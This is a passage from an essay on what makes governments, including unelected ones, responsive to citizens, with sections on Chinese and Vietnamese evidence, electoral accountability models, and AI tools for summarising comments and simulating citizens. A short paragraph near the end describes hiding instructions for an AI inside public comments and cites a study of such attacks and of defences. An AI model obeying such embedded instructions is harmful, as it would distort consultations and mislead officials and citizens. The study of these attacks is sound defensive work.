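Outsiders can also supply the information. *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates* (Anderson, Buntaine, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports a national experiment on central rules that require Chinese cities to disclose how they manage pollution. Local governments often carry out such rules badly. In the experiment, a non-governmental organisation publicly rated how well randomly chosen cities complied. Those cities complied better within a year, and the improvement lasted into a second year while the ratings continued.

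The public rating seems to have put pressure on cities by making it easier for the central government to see which ones were disobeying it. Anderson and colleagues found no increase in public or media attention to pollution, which suggests that the pressure did not come from the public.

Yan and Lyu (2026), in *The impact of local government information disclosure on county-seat development*, found a similar effect from a pilot scheme that made county governments publish more about their work. Counties in the scheme set aside more land in their main towns for public services and business than other counties did, and the effect was larger where citizens were more responsive. Yan and Lyu also describe how officials cheat when superiors judge them by results they can fake. For example, some local governments have widened the surface of rural roads while narrowing the roadbed underneath.

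When superiors and the public want different things, this kind of monitoring favours the superiors. Some of Köhler and colleagues' letters proposed a factory to make construction materials, and others proposed one to recycle waste. In a survey from the same period, 68 per cent of Chinese respondents put environmental protection ahead of job creation, yet Chinese cities were nine percentage points less likely to answer the recycling letter. The researchers attribute this to pressure from above for economic growth. German and American cities also answered the recycling letter slightly less often, so the Chinese political system may not explain the whole gap.

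Köhler and colleagues sent some letters before a national congress held every five years, around the time when superiors decide which mayors to promote, and others afterwards. Chinese cities answered the recycling letter about five percentage points more often before the congress, while replies about construction materials hardly changed. National leaders had been stressing environmental protection in their speeches, and mayors seem to have followed their lead when promotion depended on it. Residents had favoured environmental protection all along, and they benefited because national leaders had made it a priority too.

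Monitoring of this kind also stops below the top, because no office stands above the Party leadership to receive a complaint about it.

### Temples and lineages

Officials in some Chinese villages answer to the people around them as well as to their superiors. In *Accountability without Democracy*, Tsai (2007) argues that neighboring villages often differ greatly in their roads, schools and water supply, and that neither elections nor orders from above explain the differences. She attributes them to village temples, family lineages and similar groups with a sense of shared obligation.

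Tsai drew on case studies and a survey of 316 villages, and found that such groups make officials provide more when the groups are both "encompassing", meaning that everyone the official governs can belong, and "embedding", meaning that the official belongs too. The official gains standing among people whose respect matters to him if he helps to pay for a road, and loses that standing if he keeps the money for himself. If a lineage includes only half the village, its members may press the official to serve that half.

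Unlike hotline callers, these villagers can penalize officials themselves without relying on a superior to act, so a change of policy in Beijing would not remove their influence. But the method is hard to extend because it depends on an official who lives among the people he governs and cares what they think of him. Beijing has 22 million residents, and no temple group includes all of them and the mayor. Lineages may also improve services for a reason unrelated to accountability, since relatives who trust one another can raise money for a road more easily.

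### What deputies in the national congress deliver

China's National People's Congress has nearly 3,000 deputies. Provincial congresses choose them from candidates nominated by the Communist Party or organisations it leads. As of Truex's 2016 book on the National People's Congress, its full annual session had never voted down a bill. Such a legislature might seem unlikely to convey anyone's wishes.

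Zhou Hongyu, a deputy from Hubei, made 212 proposals between 2003 and 2012, many of them based on emails from the public. In 2003 he proposed free compulsory schooling in the countryside, but the finance ministry said the country could not afford it. Zhou worked out the costs with other experts, tried again in 2004 and reportedly handed the proposal to the premier. In 2006 a change in the law guaranteed rural children nine years of free schooling. This is a much larger matter than a reply to a letter, although Truex's account doesn't establish that Zhou changed what the government did.

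Truex (2016), in *Making Autocracy Work*, calls the arrangement "representation within bounds". Deputies pass on grievances about matters such as schools or health care, avoid sensitive political questions, and get a partial response from the government. The system rewards those who do this well and punishes those who do it badly. More than 500 deputies were also chief executives of companies, and Truex (2014), in *The Returns to Office in a “Rubber Stamp” Parliament*, estimated that a seat added 1.5 percentage points a year to a company's returns.

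His main evidence of responsiveness is that deputies' proposals tend to match what citizens say they want in surveys. Malesky, Todd and colleagues, who study Vietnam's national assembly, point out that such a match could also arise because deputies share the public's concerns, or because the Party chose people who do. Like the American figures on congruence, the match can't show that deputies would change their proposals if the public changed its mind.

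Official counts are even less informative, because a proposal can receive a response and still be rejected. *Lawmakers' thousands of proposals receive responses* (Cao, 2025) reports that deputies made 9,160 suggestions at the 2025 session, which went to 211 organisations, and that every one received a response on schedule. Zhou's first proposal on rural schooling also received a response, which rejected it.

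In Truex's formal model, how much representation an unelected ruler wants to provide depends on the probability that a revolution would succeed. If that probability is extremely low, Truex argues, citizens can't credibly threaten the government, so it doesn't need to follow their wishes. The model implies that better surveillance could make a secure government less responsive if it made revolt hopeless. A government might then use AI to learn more about what people want while having less reason to provide it.

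### Which demands get through

The Chinese government affects which demands can reach it by removing some of what people post online. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before censors could delete them, then checked which ones had disappeared. Posts that attacked the state, its leaders or its policies, even viciously, were no more likely to disappear than other posts. The censors concentrated on posts that might get people to act together.

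Some researchers disagree about how much criticism the censors tolerate. *Dilemma of Criticism* cites work that finds the Party also tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The findings may differ partly because a government can treat news reports more strictly than individual posts. King and colleagues' data are more than a decade old, so they can't show how much criticism the censors allow today.

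Their finding fits with the letters to county governments. Leaders can learn something useful from one person's complaint at little risk, while a complaint that brings people together could become a protest. They therefore have reason to encourage individual complaints and suppress collective ones. This limits what citizens can ask for effectively. One family can ask for Dibao, but a campaign to double it would need thousands of families to find one another and show how many they were. Citizens who want different leaders face an even greater obstacle, and some will hide that wish out of fear.

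Officials also favour some citizens over others. In Köhler and colleagues' experiment, Chinese city governments were six percentage points less likely to answer a letter from a woman than the same letter from a man. Köhler and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Distelhorst and Hou in which Chinese officials discriminated against people with Muslim names. Elected governments discriminate too, but their victims can usually organise and campaign against it.

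The man who hinted at joint action posted on a county web forum. Fewer than 5 per cent of those forums published posts immediately, so officials nearly always saw his message before his neighbours could. His hint made a reply more likely. If he had instead used social media to call his neighbours to a protest, his post would have been the kind that King and colleagues found censors were most likely to remove.

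## What do elections add to responsiveness?

Elections let people dismiss the officials who are supposed to serve them. A Chinese county official who ignores a citizen's letter may get into trouble with his superiors, but the citizen cannot dismiss him. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (1999) calls one person accountable to another if he is expected to act on the other's behalf and the other can reward or punish him for what he does. By this definition, the county official is accountable to the Party rather than to the citizen. Voters might make officials more responsive by threatening to dismiss those who ignore them, which political scientists call sanction, or by choosing people who would have listened anyway, which they call selection.

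### The threat of dismissal

Suppose that responding to a public demand costs an official 4, in whatever units she measures her own welfare. The cost may be evenings of work, or a contract she would have liked to give to a friend. Another term in office is worth 10 to her, but because it is some way off she counts it at 0.8 of its value, which is 8. If she responds, voters re-elect her. If she neglects them, they notice with probability p and vote her out. Neglect therefore costs her 8p on average, and she responds only if

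8p > 4,

which means that p must be above one half.

If another term were worth 20, she would respond to voters as long as they noticed more than one in four cases of neglect. If the law barred her from running again, another term would be worth nothing, and she would neglect voters however closely they watched. An official who never faces an election would do the same, unless somebody else could punish her.

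Voters who blame officials for droughts and shark attacks weaken the threat of dismissal as a reason to respond. If voters dismiss neglectful officials 70 per cent of the time and responsive ones 30 per cent of the time, responding improves an official's chance of staying by only 40 percentage points. If staying is worth 8 to her, that improvement is worth 3.2, less than the 4 she loses by responding.

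Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, worked out how voters should use the threat of removal when they can see results but not effort. In a simple version of his model, an official learns how favourable conditions are, measured by a number θ between 0 and 1, and then chooses her effort, a. Voters see only the product aθ, which might represent the state of the roads, and re-elect her if it reaches a target K. She has no reason to exceed the target, so she puts in either K/θ, which is just enough, or nothing.

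If keeping her job is worth 8 units of effort to her, she will try only when the effort required, K/θ, is 8 or less. With a target of 2, she tries whenever θ is at least 0.25. If all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely, voters get 2 three-quarters of the time, or 1.5 on average. With a target of 6, they get 6 a quarter of the time, which is also 1.5 on average. The best target is 4, which she meets half the time, for an average of 2. Very demanding voters do badly because an official who expects to lose anyway stops trying.

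Ferejohn concluded that voters should hold officials to the same target for ever. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found an error in the proof. If the target will be strict in later years, the official expects to lose office sooner, so office is worth less now and the threat of dismissal is weaker. Voters do better by starting with a strict target and relaxing it over time. In the simplest case, where a dismissed official never returns, the chance that the official loses office starts at 50 per cent and falls towards about 32 per cent.

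Divided voters are a more serious problem. Suppose three residents will each re-elect the mayor only if she does 2 units of repairs on their own street. She needs two votes, so she repairs two streets and ignores the third. The resident of the third street would do better to ask for 1 unit, because the mayor would then repair his street instead of one of the others. The resident who loses out then has to lower her own demand, and so on until the mayor can win re-election without repairing anything. Ferejohn shows that voters can escape this by judging the city's roads as a whole instead of their own street. But they would have to agree on what good performance is. Sanction should therefore work best for things that nearly everybody wants, such as honest accounts and passable roads, and less well where people want opposite policies.

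Voting officials out also requires someone ready to replace them. Ferejohn suggests that one-party states, in which he includes the American South, may protect officials by controlling who can enter politics.

### Choosing people who would listen anyway

Elections can help voters by replacing unresponsive officials, even when the threat of dismissal is too weak to change anyone's behaviour. This effect disappears if all politicians are alike, as Ferejohn assumed. Suppose instead that half of all candidates share the public's wishes and always respond, the rest never do, and voters notice neglect 40 per cent of the time. In the earlier example, the threat would be worth only 3.2, so a self-interested official would ignore it. But voters would dismiss 40 per cent of the neglectful officials, and half of the replacements would be responsive. The share of responsive officials would rise from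 50 per cent to 60 per cent after one election and 68 per cent after two.

Fearon argued that using elections to select good officials can interfere with using them to reward or punish past conduct. When candidates differ, voters do best to choose whoever looks better for the next term, even if that means re-electing someone who neglected them or removing someone who worked hard. Officials who expect this have less reason to serve voters.

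Term limits for American governors help to separate the effect of wanting re-election from the effect of voters keeping better governors, because some states have allowed one term and others two. Among first-term governors, only those allowed a second term have the incentive to seek re-election. Governors in a second and final term also lack that incentive, but voters have already judged their record and approved it. Other things being equal, economic growth is higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs are lower, under governors who can run again than under those who can't, and under re-elected governors than under first-term ones. So both effects seem to be real, though growth and low borrowing costs are signs of competent government, and some voters would have preferred more spending.

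### If an AI system makes the decision

An AI system that decides which roads to repair may have no private cost of effort and no wish to stay in office. The threat of dismissal would then have no effect on it. It would also be unnecessary, because a system built to do what residents want would do so without a reward. (A system that did value staying in use would have the same motive as the official to appear responsive.)

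But somebody has to set the system's goal, and that person faces the same incentive problem. Suppose a mayor can change how much weight the software gives to each district. If he lets it follow residents' requests, he gives up the chance to favour the district where his friends own property, a benefit worth 4 to him. With the same numbers as before, he will leave the weights alone only if voters would notice a change more than half the time. They may be less likely to notice altered software than a mayor sending every repair crew to the same street. If he faces no election, and nobody else can punish him, he loses nothing by changing the weights.

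AI can still make it easier for a government to respond to people. Suppose that 3 of the 4 units of burden on the mayor come from reading requests and organising repairs, and only 1 from the favours he gives up. If software takes over the work, he will respond as long as voters notice neglect more than one time in eight. Even an unelected mayor would need only a little goodwill to respond. But software doesn't help when the whole burden comes from the mayor wanting something different from what residents want. AI should therefore improve an unelected government's responsiveness on broken lifts more than on taxes, land or political rights.

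AI governance also has a counterpart to selecting officials through elections. An authority can test several AI systems on thousands of past requests before adopting one. This is a far more thorough test than any candidate for office goes through, but the authority decides what counts as passing.

### When Chinese villages began to vote

The best evidence on what elections add would come from introducing them and changing nothing else about a government. China came close to doing this in its villages. In the 1980s some 700,000 village governments ran the daily affairs of nearly a billion people, and the central government had little idea what most of them were doing. In 1987 Peng Zhen, a senior leader who favoured village elections, asked, "Who supervises rural cadres?" He thought the Party could not do it even with 48 hours in a day.

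A law passed that year led provinces to let villagers elect the village chairman, whom the Party had previously appointed. The village Party secretary remained unelected, and there were no opposition parties. Most villages had held a vote by the late 1990s.

Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel and colleagues collected the administrative records of 217 villages from 1986 to 2005 for *The Rise and Fall of Local Elections in China* (2021). Villages began voting in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in a village after its first election with changes over the same years in villages that had not yet voted. Higher authorities decided the timing, and within provinces it had no clear relation to a village's income, size, earlier spending or other recorded characteristics.

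| Yearly outcome in a village | Average | Change after the first election |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public works paid for by villagers | 94,600 yuan | +166,040 yuan |
| Land leased to businesses | 7.4 hectares | −4.1 hectares |
| Exemptions from the One Child Policy | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Chance of permanent loss of land to the state | 2% | −1.3 percentage points |

Villagers wanted all four changes. They suspected that leases to businesses enriched village leaders, and the One Child Policy was widely hated. The increase in public works is larger than the average because villages had spent almost nothing before they voted and then spent heavily on schools, roads and irrigation. The two estimates for land are less certain than the others and narrowly miss the loosest conventional test of statistical significance. Higher levels of government did not change how much money they sent to the villages,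 so it is unlikely that they had simply begun to treat the voting villages better.

The One Child exemptions are especially informative because village officials could not please both the national leaders and the villagers. After elections, they moved closer to what the villagers wanted. Chairmen who granted more exemptions were more likely to win re-election.

Elections may have contributed both by making chairmen answerable to voters and by changing who became chairman. Elected chairmen were on average 2.6 years younger than their predecessors and had about half a year more schooling, though the evidence on schooling is weaker. The age and schooling of the unelected Party secretaries did not clearly change. Power also shifted from the secretaries to the elected chairmen. After elections began, chairmen signed more decisions alone across four important kinds, including public investment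 and the division of land. Part of the effect may therefore come from giving a different official more power, in addition to making that official face voters.

People who were 25 or younger when elections reached their county later expressed more trust in local officials than older residents did, but no more trust in neighbours or doctors. That seems a good result for a government worried about rural discontent, yet from the early 2000s the authorities took back much of the chairmen's power.

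A national reform in 2003 stopped villages from raising fees for public works. Many counties then required villages to get permission before spending their own funds, or sent officials there for a day or two a week. Villages still held elections, but the winners could decide less. In villages close to the county seat, a typical rise in county revenue relative to the local economy was associated with chairmen signing alone on about 0.5 fewer of the four decisions, on average. The drop was smaller in more distant villages.

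Martinez-Bravo and colleagues explain the rise and the decline by the cost of supervision. A poor government that can't watch its village officials may let villagers do it and put up with some disobedience in return. Once it can afford its own inspectors, it prefers to have its orders carried out. The evidence on the decline is weaker than the evidence on the introduction of elections, because richer counties may differ from poorer ones in other ways. The pattern did hold up when the researchers allowed for several of these differences. If they are right, AI that lets a county supervise distant villages cheaply could remove one of the few reasons an unelected government has for allowing local elections.

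### A reminder to Vietnamese delegates

Vietnam has one legal party, but its national assembly elections offer voters roughly two approved candidates for each seat. In 2016, 48 per cent of the Party members who stood for a seat lost. Malesky, Todd and Tran tested whether this limited competition affects what delegates do.

Before a debate on the labour code in May 2019, researchers randomly divided 470 delegates into groups. Some received a sheet showing what citizens in their province thought of proposed changes, such as a higher retirement age. Others received the same kind of sheet about the views of businesses, and a control group received neither. The covering letter, also assigned at random, reminded some delegates of the election due in 2021 and others of an official resolution telling them to reflect the public's views.

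In the control group, 41 per cent of delegates spoke about the labour code. Citizens' opinions and the election reminder together raised that share by about 15 percentage points. Citizens' opinions and the reminder about the resolution raised it by only 5 points, too small a rise to distinguish from chance. About 12 per cent of the control group made a suggestion that appeared in the final law, and the share was 8 points higher among delegates who got citizens' opinions and the election reminder. Information about what businesses wanted had little effect with either letter.

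So knowing what people wanted was not enough to make a clear difference. Officials in an unelected government might likewise make little use of the results from even an excellent system for measuring opinion. But the experiment varied a reminder, not the election itself, and several of the estimates are barely distinguishable from chance. Opinion also differed so little between provinces that the study can't show that delegates followed their own voters in particular.

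The effect was also strongest among the delegates least likely to lose. The combination raised the chance of speaking by 22 percentage points among delegates with safe seats, compared with 4 points among those who had faced close contests. Malesky and colleagues suggest that safe delegates want a landslide because the Party promotes popular politicians. If so, the reward comes from the Party, which uses votes as evidence of popularity. But delegates in close contests already spoke more often without the letter, so they may not have needed a reminder.

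### Regulators and mayors

Voters can lose influence over a decision even when they elect the government that makes it. In some American states, voters elect the commissioners who regulate electricity companies, while in others politicians appoint them. In *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, Besley and Coate (2003) found that states with elected regulators had lower electricity prices.

They attribute this to the number of issues each vote decides. Most people choose a governor on issues such as schools or taxes, and few would change their vote over electricity bills. Power companies care a great deal about those bills, so a governor can appoint a regulator who pleases them and lose hardly any support. Voters who choose the regulator directly have only one issue to judge. The states might differ in other ways that affect prices, but the finding suggests that citizens get more responsiveness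 on a subject if they can vote on it separately. It compares two kinds of electoral control, because people in states with appointed regulators still elect the governor.

Brazil offers a clearer test of whether the threat of losing office restrains politicians, because mayors there may serve only two terms in a row. The federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited how they spent federal money. Using these audits, Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, found less corruption among mayors who could run again than among those in their final term. Final-term mayors had already won re-election, so if voters were good at removing corrupt mayors, this group should have been more honest. That makes the threat of losing office the likelier explanation, although some of the difference could come from final-term mayors having had more practice at stealing.

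The gap was larger where courts were less likely to punish corruption. This fits the worked example, in which an election adds most when nobody else can impose a penalty. Independent courts and auditors might therefore produce some of the same honesty in a government without elections, at least among officials they can punish. But officials who are honest about money can still be unresponsive. A court can convict a mayor for stealing the school budget, but it usually can't punish him for building a stadium when residents wanted a school.

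### When officials follow voters into a mistake

Elections can also push officials to do what the public wants when they believe something else would work better. Suppose residents want their city to dredge a river to prevent floods. The mayor's engineers convince her that restoring wetlands upstream would work better, but the difference will take ten years to show. Suppose also that she values winning the next election at 8 and doing what she believes is right at 3. If refusing to dredge would make her lose the election, she dredges. An unelected mayor with the same conscience would restore the wetlands. The elected mayor is more responsive, but her residents have more floods than they would under the unelected mayor.

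Economists call this pandering. In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole use a model to weigh pandering against the benefits of elections, which let the public choose and discipline officials. They compare decisions made by direct vote, by elected "politicians" and by "judges" who do not face re-election. The case for judges is strongest when voters know little about the choice and its results appear slowly. If the benefits of restoring the wetlands were visible within a year, the mayor could restore them and win re-election on the result.

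Pandering can also hurt minorities. If a road benefits each of 60 residents by 1 unit and harms each of the other 40 by 5, the total harm is more than three times the total benefit. An official who needs a majority of votes still has a reason to build it. An unelected official can refuse, but he can also build a road that harms all 100 residents and benefits only himself.

An approaching election can affect decisions about individuals. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, found that trial judges in Pennsylvania gave harsher sentences as their next vote came closer. Judges may fear that voters will hear about a lenient sentence if the offender commits another crime, whereas hardly anybody hears about a sentence that was too long. In terms of the worked example, p is high for sentences that are too lenient and low for those that are too harsh. This pattern is hard to defend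 as responsiveness. Even if the public wants harsher sentences, it presumably wants them every year, and a defendant's punishment shouldn't depend on how soon the judge faces a vote.

Economic policy raises a similar worry. If voters judge a government mainly on recent months, it has a reason to produce good economic news just before an election and delay the economic costs until afterward. Ferejohn cites research suggesting that these policy cycles may disappear if voters take economic constraints into account.

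### Which decisions suit appointed officials?

Democracies already give many decisions to people whom voters cannot remove, such as central bankers and most judges. Alesina and Tabellini (2007) examine when this makes sense in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*. They assume that a politician wants to do well enough to win re-election, while an appointed official wants a reputation for competence, perhaps to get a better job. The appointed official is the better choice for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort, or when it is very uncertain whether the person in charge has that ability. In related work, they extend this to tasks where politicians are tempted to think only of the short term, or where powerful groups have a lot at stake.

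Elected politicians do better than appointed officials when the public's wishes are uncertain or likely to change, because they have a reason to notice and adjust. They also have an advantage when a policy hurts some people and the government needs to compensate them through another policy. By these standards, setting interest rates suits appointed officials, and deciding how much to spend on pensions suits elected ones. Much of the work that governments now consider giving to AI, such as scheduling inspections or forecasting demand for hospital beds, resembles technical tasks like setting interest rates.

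This argument supports appointing some officials within a democracy, where elected politicians write the law that a central bank follows and can change it if the public changes its mind. An unelected government can appoint equally able technicians, but its citizens have no peaceful way to replace the people who instruct those technicians, and so lose some protection against disaster.

Even in a democracy, it can be hard to decide whether elected or appointed officials should handle a task. Electricity regulation is technical, takes years to show results and attracts heavy lobbying, all of which favour an appointed regulator by Alesina and Tabellini's criteria. Yet Besley and Coate found lower prices where voters choose the regulator. Elected regulators might be standing up to the companies, or they might be pleasing today's customers by leaving too little money to maintain the network, and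 we can't tell which by comparing bills.

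## Can AI find out what people want without a vote?

A government learns very little from a vote about what people want. Someone who chooses between two candidates every four years doesn't say which of their policies she likes, how strongly she feels, or whether she would have preferred something neither offered. But she decides for herself how to vote, she votes in secret, and her vote counts as much as anyone else's.

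AI could add detail about what people want. In 2022 researchers took 67 proposals from the programmes of Brazil's two main presidential candidates. A voter who wanted to compare every proposal with every other would face 2,211 pairs, too many for anyone to finish. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can guess the missing answers from a few real ones. It can also look for people's wishes in what they write to the government or what they buy.

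### Summaries of public comments

Many governments receive more comments than their officials can read. Beth Simone Noveck, who trains public servants in consulting citizens, writes in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026) that AI can often sort and summarise comments in hours, work that used to take teams days or weeks. The software translates comments where necessary, groups those that make similar points, and summarises each group.

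Any summary leaves things out. Suppose 10,000 residents comment on a planned tram line, and 200 point out that people in wheelchairs couldn't board. A summary of the ten most common themes might omit this, although planners need to hear it most. Noveck wants summaries to preserve disagreement and link each claim to the comments behind it, so that the people who wrote them can object. Officials could also read a random sample of 300 comments, about six of which would mention wheelchairs.

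It is less clear how accurate such summaries are when thousands of people comment. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers had to split 100 people into groups of 20 or fewer because the model could not take in more text at once. Newer models can take in far more, but they may not give each comment equal attention.

Platforms such as Polis and Remesh collect answers that are easier to check. Participants write short statements and vote on those of others. Nobody votes on every statement, so most of the possible votes are missing. Remesh, which the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, predicts the missing votes and is reportedly right 75 to 80 per cent of the time. If a participant voted on 30 of 500 statements, the software would predict her other 470 votes and get roughly 94 to 118 of them wrong.

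### Simulated citizens

A government could also ask an AI model to answer as a particular person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours on their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, and played economic games for real money. The researchers gave a language model one person's interview, told it to imitate that person, and asked it the survey questions that did not overlap with the interview.

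People aren't perfectly consistent, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later. The latest version of the study, which mainly uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, measures how often the model's guesses match people's first answers and how often people's own second answers match their first.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched |
| --- | --- |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
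| Age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of this work became known for a figure of 85 per cent. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, that was a share of people's own consistency and not the rate at which answers matched. On the same scale, the interview in the table scores 87 per cent, since 69.4 is 87 per cent of 79.5. That sounds impressive until one works out that giving everybody the most common answer scores 75. A more useful calculation is how far the best simulation without special training gets from that crude guess towards the person's own consistency:

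(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67,

or two-thirds of the way. Demographic facts alone get almost nowhere. The interviews needn't be long, though. When Park and colleagues threw away 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

A method can predict individuals fairly well and still misrepresent the population. Suppose 70 of 100 residents want cars banned from a street, and nothing in the data shows which 70. The best guess for each resident is that they want the ban. That guess is right 70 per cent of the time, but it produces a simulated town in which all 100 residents want the ban.

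The real simulations make a milder version of this mistake. Those built from demographic facts had only 70 per cent of the spread of opinion found among the participants, and those built from interviews and surveys had 87 per cent. They also made people too predictable. The average correlation between participants' ideology and their other attitudes was 0.26, but it was 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in the interview and survey simulations. A conservative who wants higher taxes is therefore likely to be simulated as a more ordinary conservative. On the games played for money, the interviews didn't help, and no simulation predicted people's choices better than the average choice did.

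Simulating groups avoids the cost of interviews. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that runs on a laptop and correctly predicts the direction of differences between groups 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics. On questions held back from training, about 4.5 per cent of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real ones. Using the national figure instead gave an error of 5.6 per cent, so the simulation was only about one percentage point better.

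*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) uses simulated adults with different skills to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. Simulations like this could be a cheap way to find objections before a real consultation. But if a government used them instead of a consultation, it would have no answers from real people to check them against.

### Predicting policy choices in Brazil

The Brazilian proposals come from a test closer to actual politics. César Hidalgo, who proposed that citizens train bots to negotiate laws for them, worked on it with two colleagues. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) draws on 8,719 choices that 267 volunteers made between pairs of proposals. One pair might be action against tax evasion and the privatisation of state companies. The researchers trained language models on half the volunteers' choices and on facts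 such as their age, education, location and political orientation. The models then predicted the other half's choices from the same kinds of facts.

The best model predicted volunteers' choices correctly 77 per cent of the time, and the next three scored 69 or 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The models usually did better than a rule that people always prefer their own side's proposals. When left-wing volunteers chose between one of Lula's proposals and one from outside his programme, the rule was right 71 per cent of the time and every model was right at least 80 per cent of the time. The models could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the rule does not apply.

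In this test, though, the researchers gave the models only each volunteer's demographic details and politics. Two women of the same age, city, education and politics would get identical predictions, even if they disagreed. The models were also more accurate for liberals and graduates than for other people, so a government that relied on the models would misread some groups more often. In some cases, a model gave the same answer less than 70 per cent of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the two proposals.

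Gudiño and colleagues also tested whether predictions could stretch a small survey. They scored each proposal by its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won:

Wᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ / Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ),

where wᵢⱼ is the number of times people chose proposal i over proposal j. They then compared the scores from a sample with the scores from all 267 volunteers. A random 5 per cent, about 13 people, accounted for only some 30 per cent of the variation in the full scores. Adding a model's predictions for other volunteers raised this to about 75 per cent. With a quarter of the volunteers in the sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. So predictions help most when a government has asked hardly anybody, and it could also solve that problem by asking more people.

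The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and current ones might well do better. But stronger models would not fix the sample of volunteers, which was not representative of Brazilians.

### Purchases, journeys and searches

Data democracy would go further and infer people's wishes from what they do. The mathematics is older than modern AI. In the late 1970s Jean-François Steiner asked people to rate 200 or 300 words on a seven-point scale, and looked for a few hidden dimensions that would account for most of the differences in their ratings. One of them seemed to run from duty to pleasure. Revel and Pénigaud explain that online shops and film services now find similar dimensions in what their customers choose.

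The social network X uses a simple formula of this kind to predict whether a user will find a fact-checking note helpful:

v = m + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here m is the overall average rating, iᵤ is how generously the user rates notes, iₙ is how helpful people in general find the note, and fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a hidden dimension. If m is 0.5 and iᵤ and iₙ are each 0.1, they add up to 0.7. If fᵤ is 0.8 and fₙ is −0.5, multiplying them gives −0.4, which lowers the prediction to 0.3. The same method predicts purchases when the notes are replaced with products. To predict views on policy, a government would also need some people's real answers to learn which purchases go with which opinions.

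In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) cite research in which language models inferred people's political preferences from as little as a single tweet. But the Brazilian results show that knowing which political side a person is on leaves out much of what they want.

Behaviour also depends on what is available and what people can afford. If 900 of 1,000 commuters drive to work, journey data will suggest that they want better roads. Perhaps 600 of them would rather take a train, but there is no line. Relying on purchases has further drawbacks because rich people buy more and, as Lechterman objects, people buy some things on impulse.

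### Wishes that change, and people who play the system

Asking people directly doesn't produce fixed answers either. Park and colleagues' participants changed about a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks, without anyone trying to persuade them. Some changes were probably due to carelessness, but others may have been second thoughts. Deliberative polls try to capture second thoughts by questioning a representative sample, letting its members study and discuss an issue, and then questioning them again. A model trained only on the first answers would learn to predict opinions that people might abandon after a weekend of discussion.

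People will also behave differently once they know the government is using their behaviour to make decisions. Suppose a city plans its buses from phone-location data, and one neighbourhood finds out. A few dozen residents could leave old phones on the bus they want to keep. The data would then reflect who had spare phones and free time, as well as who needed the bus.

A newer trick is to hide an instruction to the AI in a written comment, telling it to stress one view or ignore another. Ballots don't carry this risk, because nothing a voter writes on one can change how officials count the others. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, simulates hidden-instruction attacks using opinions from a British experiment, and finds that their success depends on how opinion is divided and what rhetoric the attacker uses. He also tests defences, including software that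 detects the instructions and training that makes a model more resistant.

### When people hide what they want

All these methods become less reliable if people are afraid. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for publicly misrepresenting what one wants, out of fear or for advantage. A person who dislikes a policy gains little by saying so, because one voice rarely changes anything, but may lose their job or suffer worse.

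Silence can hide a lot of opposition. Suppose ten villagers dislike a land tax. Two of them will say so once one other person has, a third once two have, a fourth once three have, and so on. Nobody wants to go first, so a survey finds no opposition. Then one of the first two loses his temper over a bill and complains. The other joins him, then the third, and soon all ten are complaining. Nobody has changed his mind about the tax, but a government that relied on the survey would have had no warning of the complaints.

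Researchers can get round some of this fear with a *list experiment*. They give half the respondents three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half get the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the central government". If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 70 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement, and almost nobody has to reveal their own opinion. The method is less precise than asking directly. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error might be eight percentage points, against two for a direct question to all 2,000.

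*Making the List*, by Nicholson and Huang, reports that 94.6 per cent of Chinese respondents to the 2018 World Values Survey expressed trust in the national government. The first major list experiment, by Wenfang Tang, found that direct questions missed only about four percentage points of distrust, but later experiments found that they missed more. Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects results that put trust in or support for national leaders or the central government at between 62 and 77 per cent. The studies differ in their samples and questions, which may explain part of the range. People who fear being traced through an online survey may also hide their views, even in a list experiment.

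On all these estimates, most Chinese people support or trust their national leaders, but some people hide their doubts when asked directly. If 66 per cent trust the government and 95 per cent say they do, then 34 per cent lack that trust and only 5 per cent admit it. An AI system trained on the direct answers would find about one in seven of the doubters. The government could use a list experiment to estimate how many doubters there are, but not to identify them, and a personal simulation requires each individual's views.

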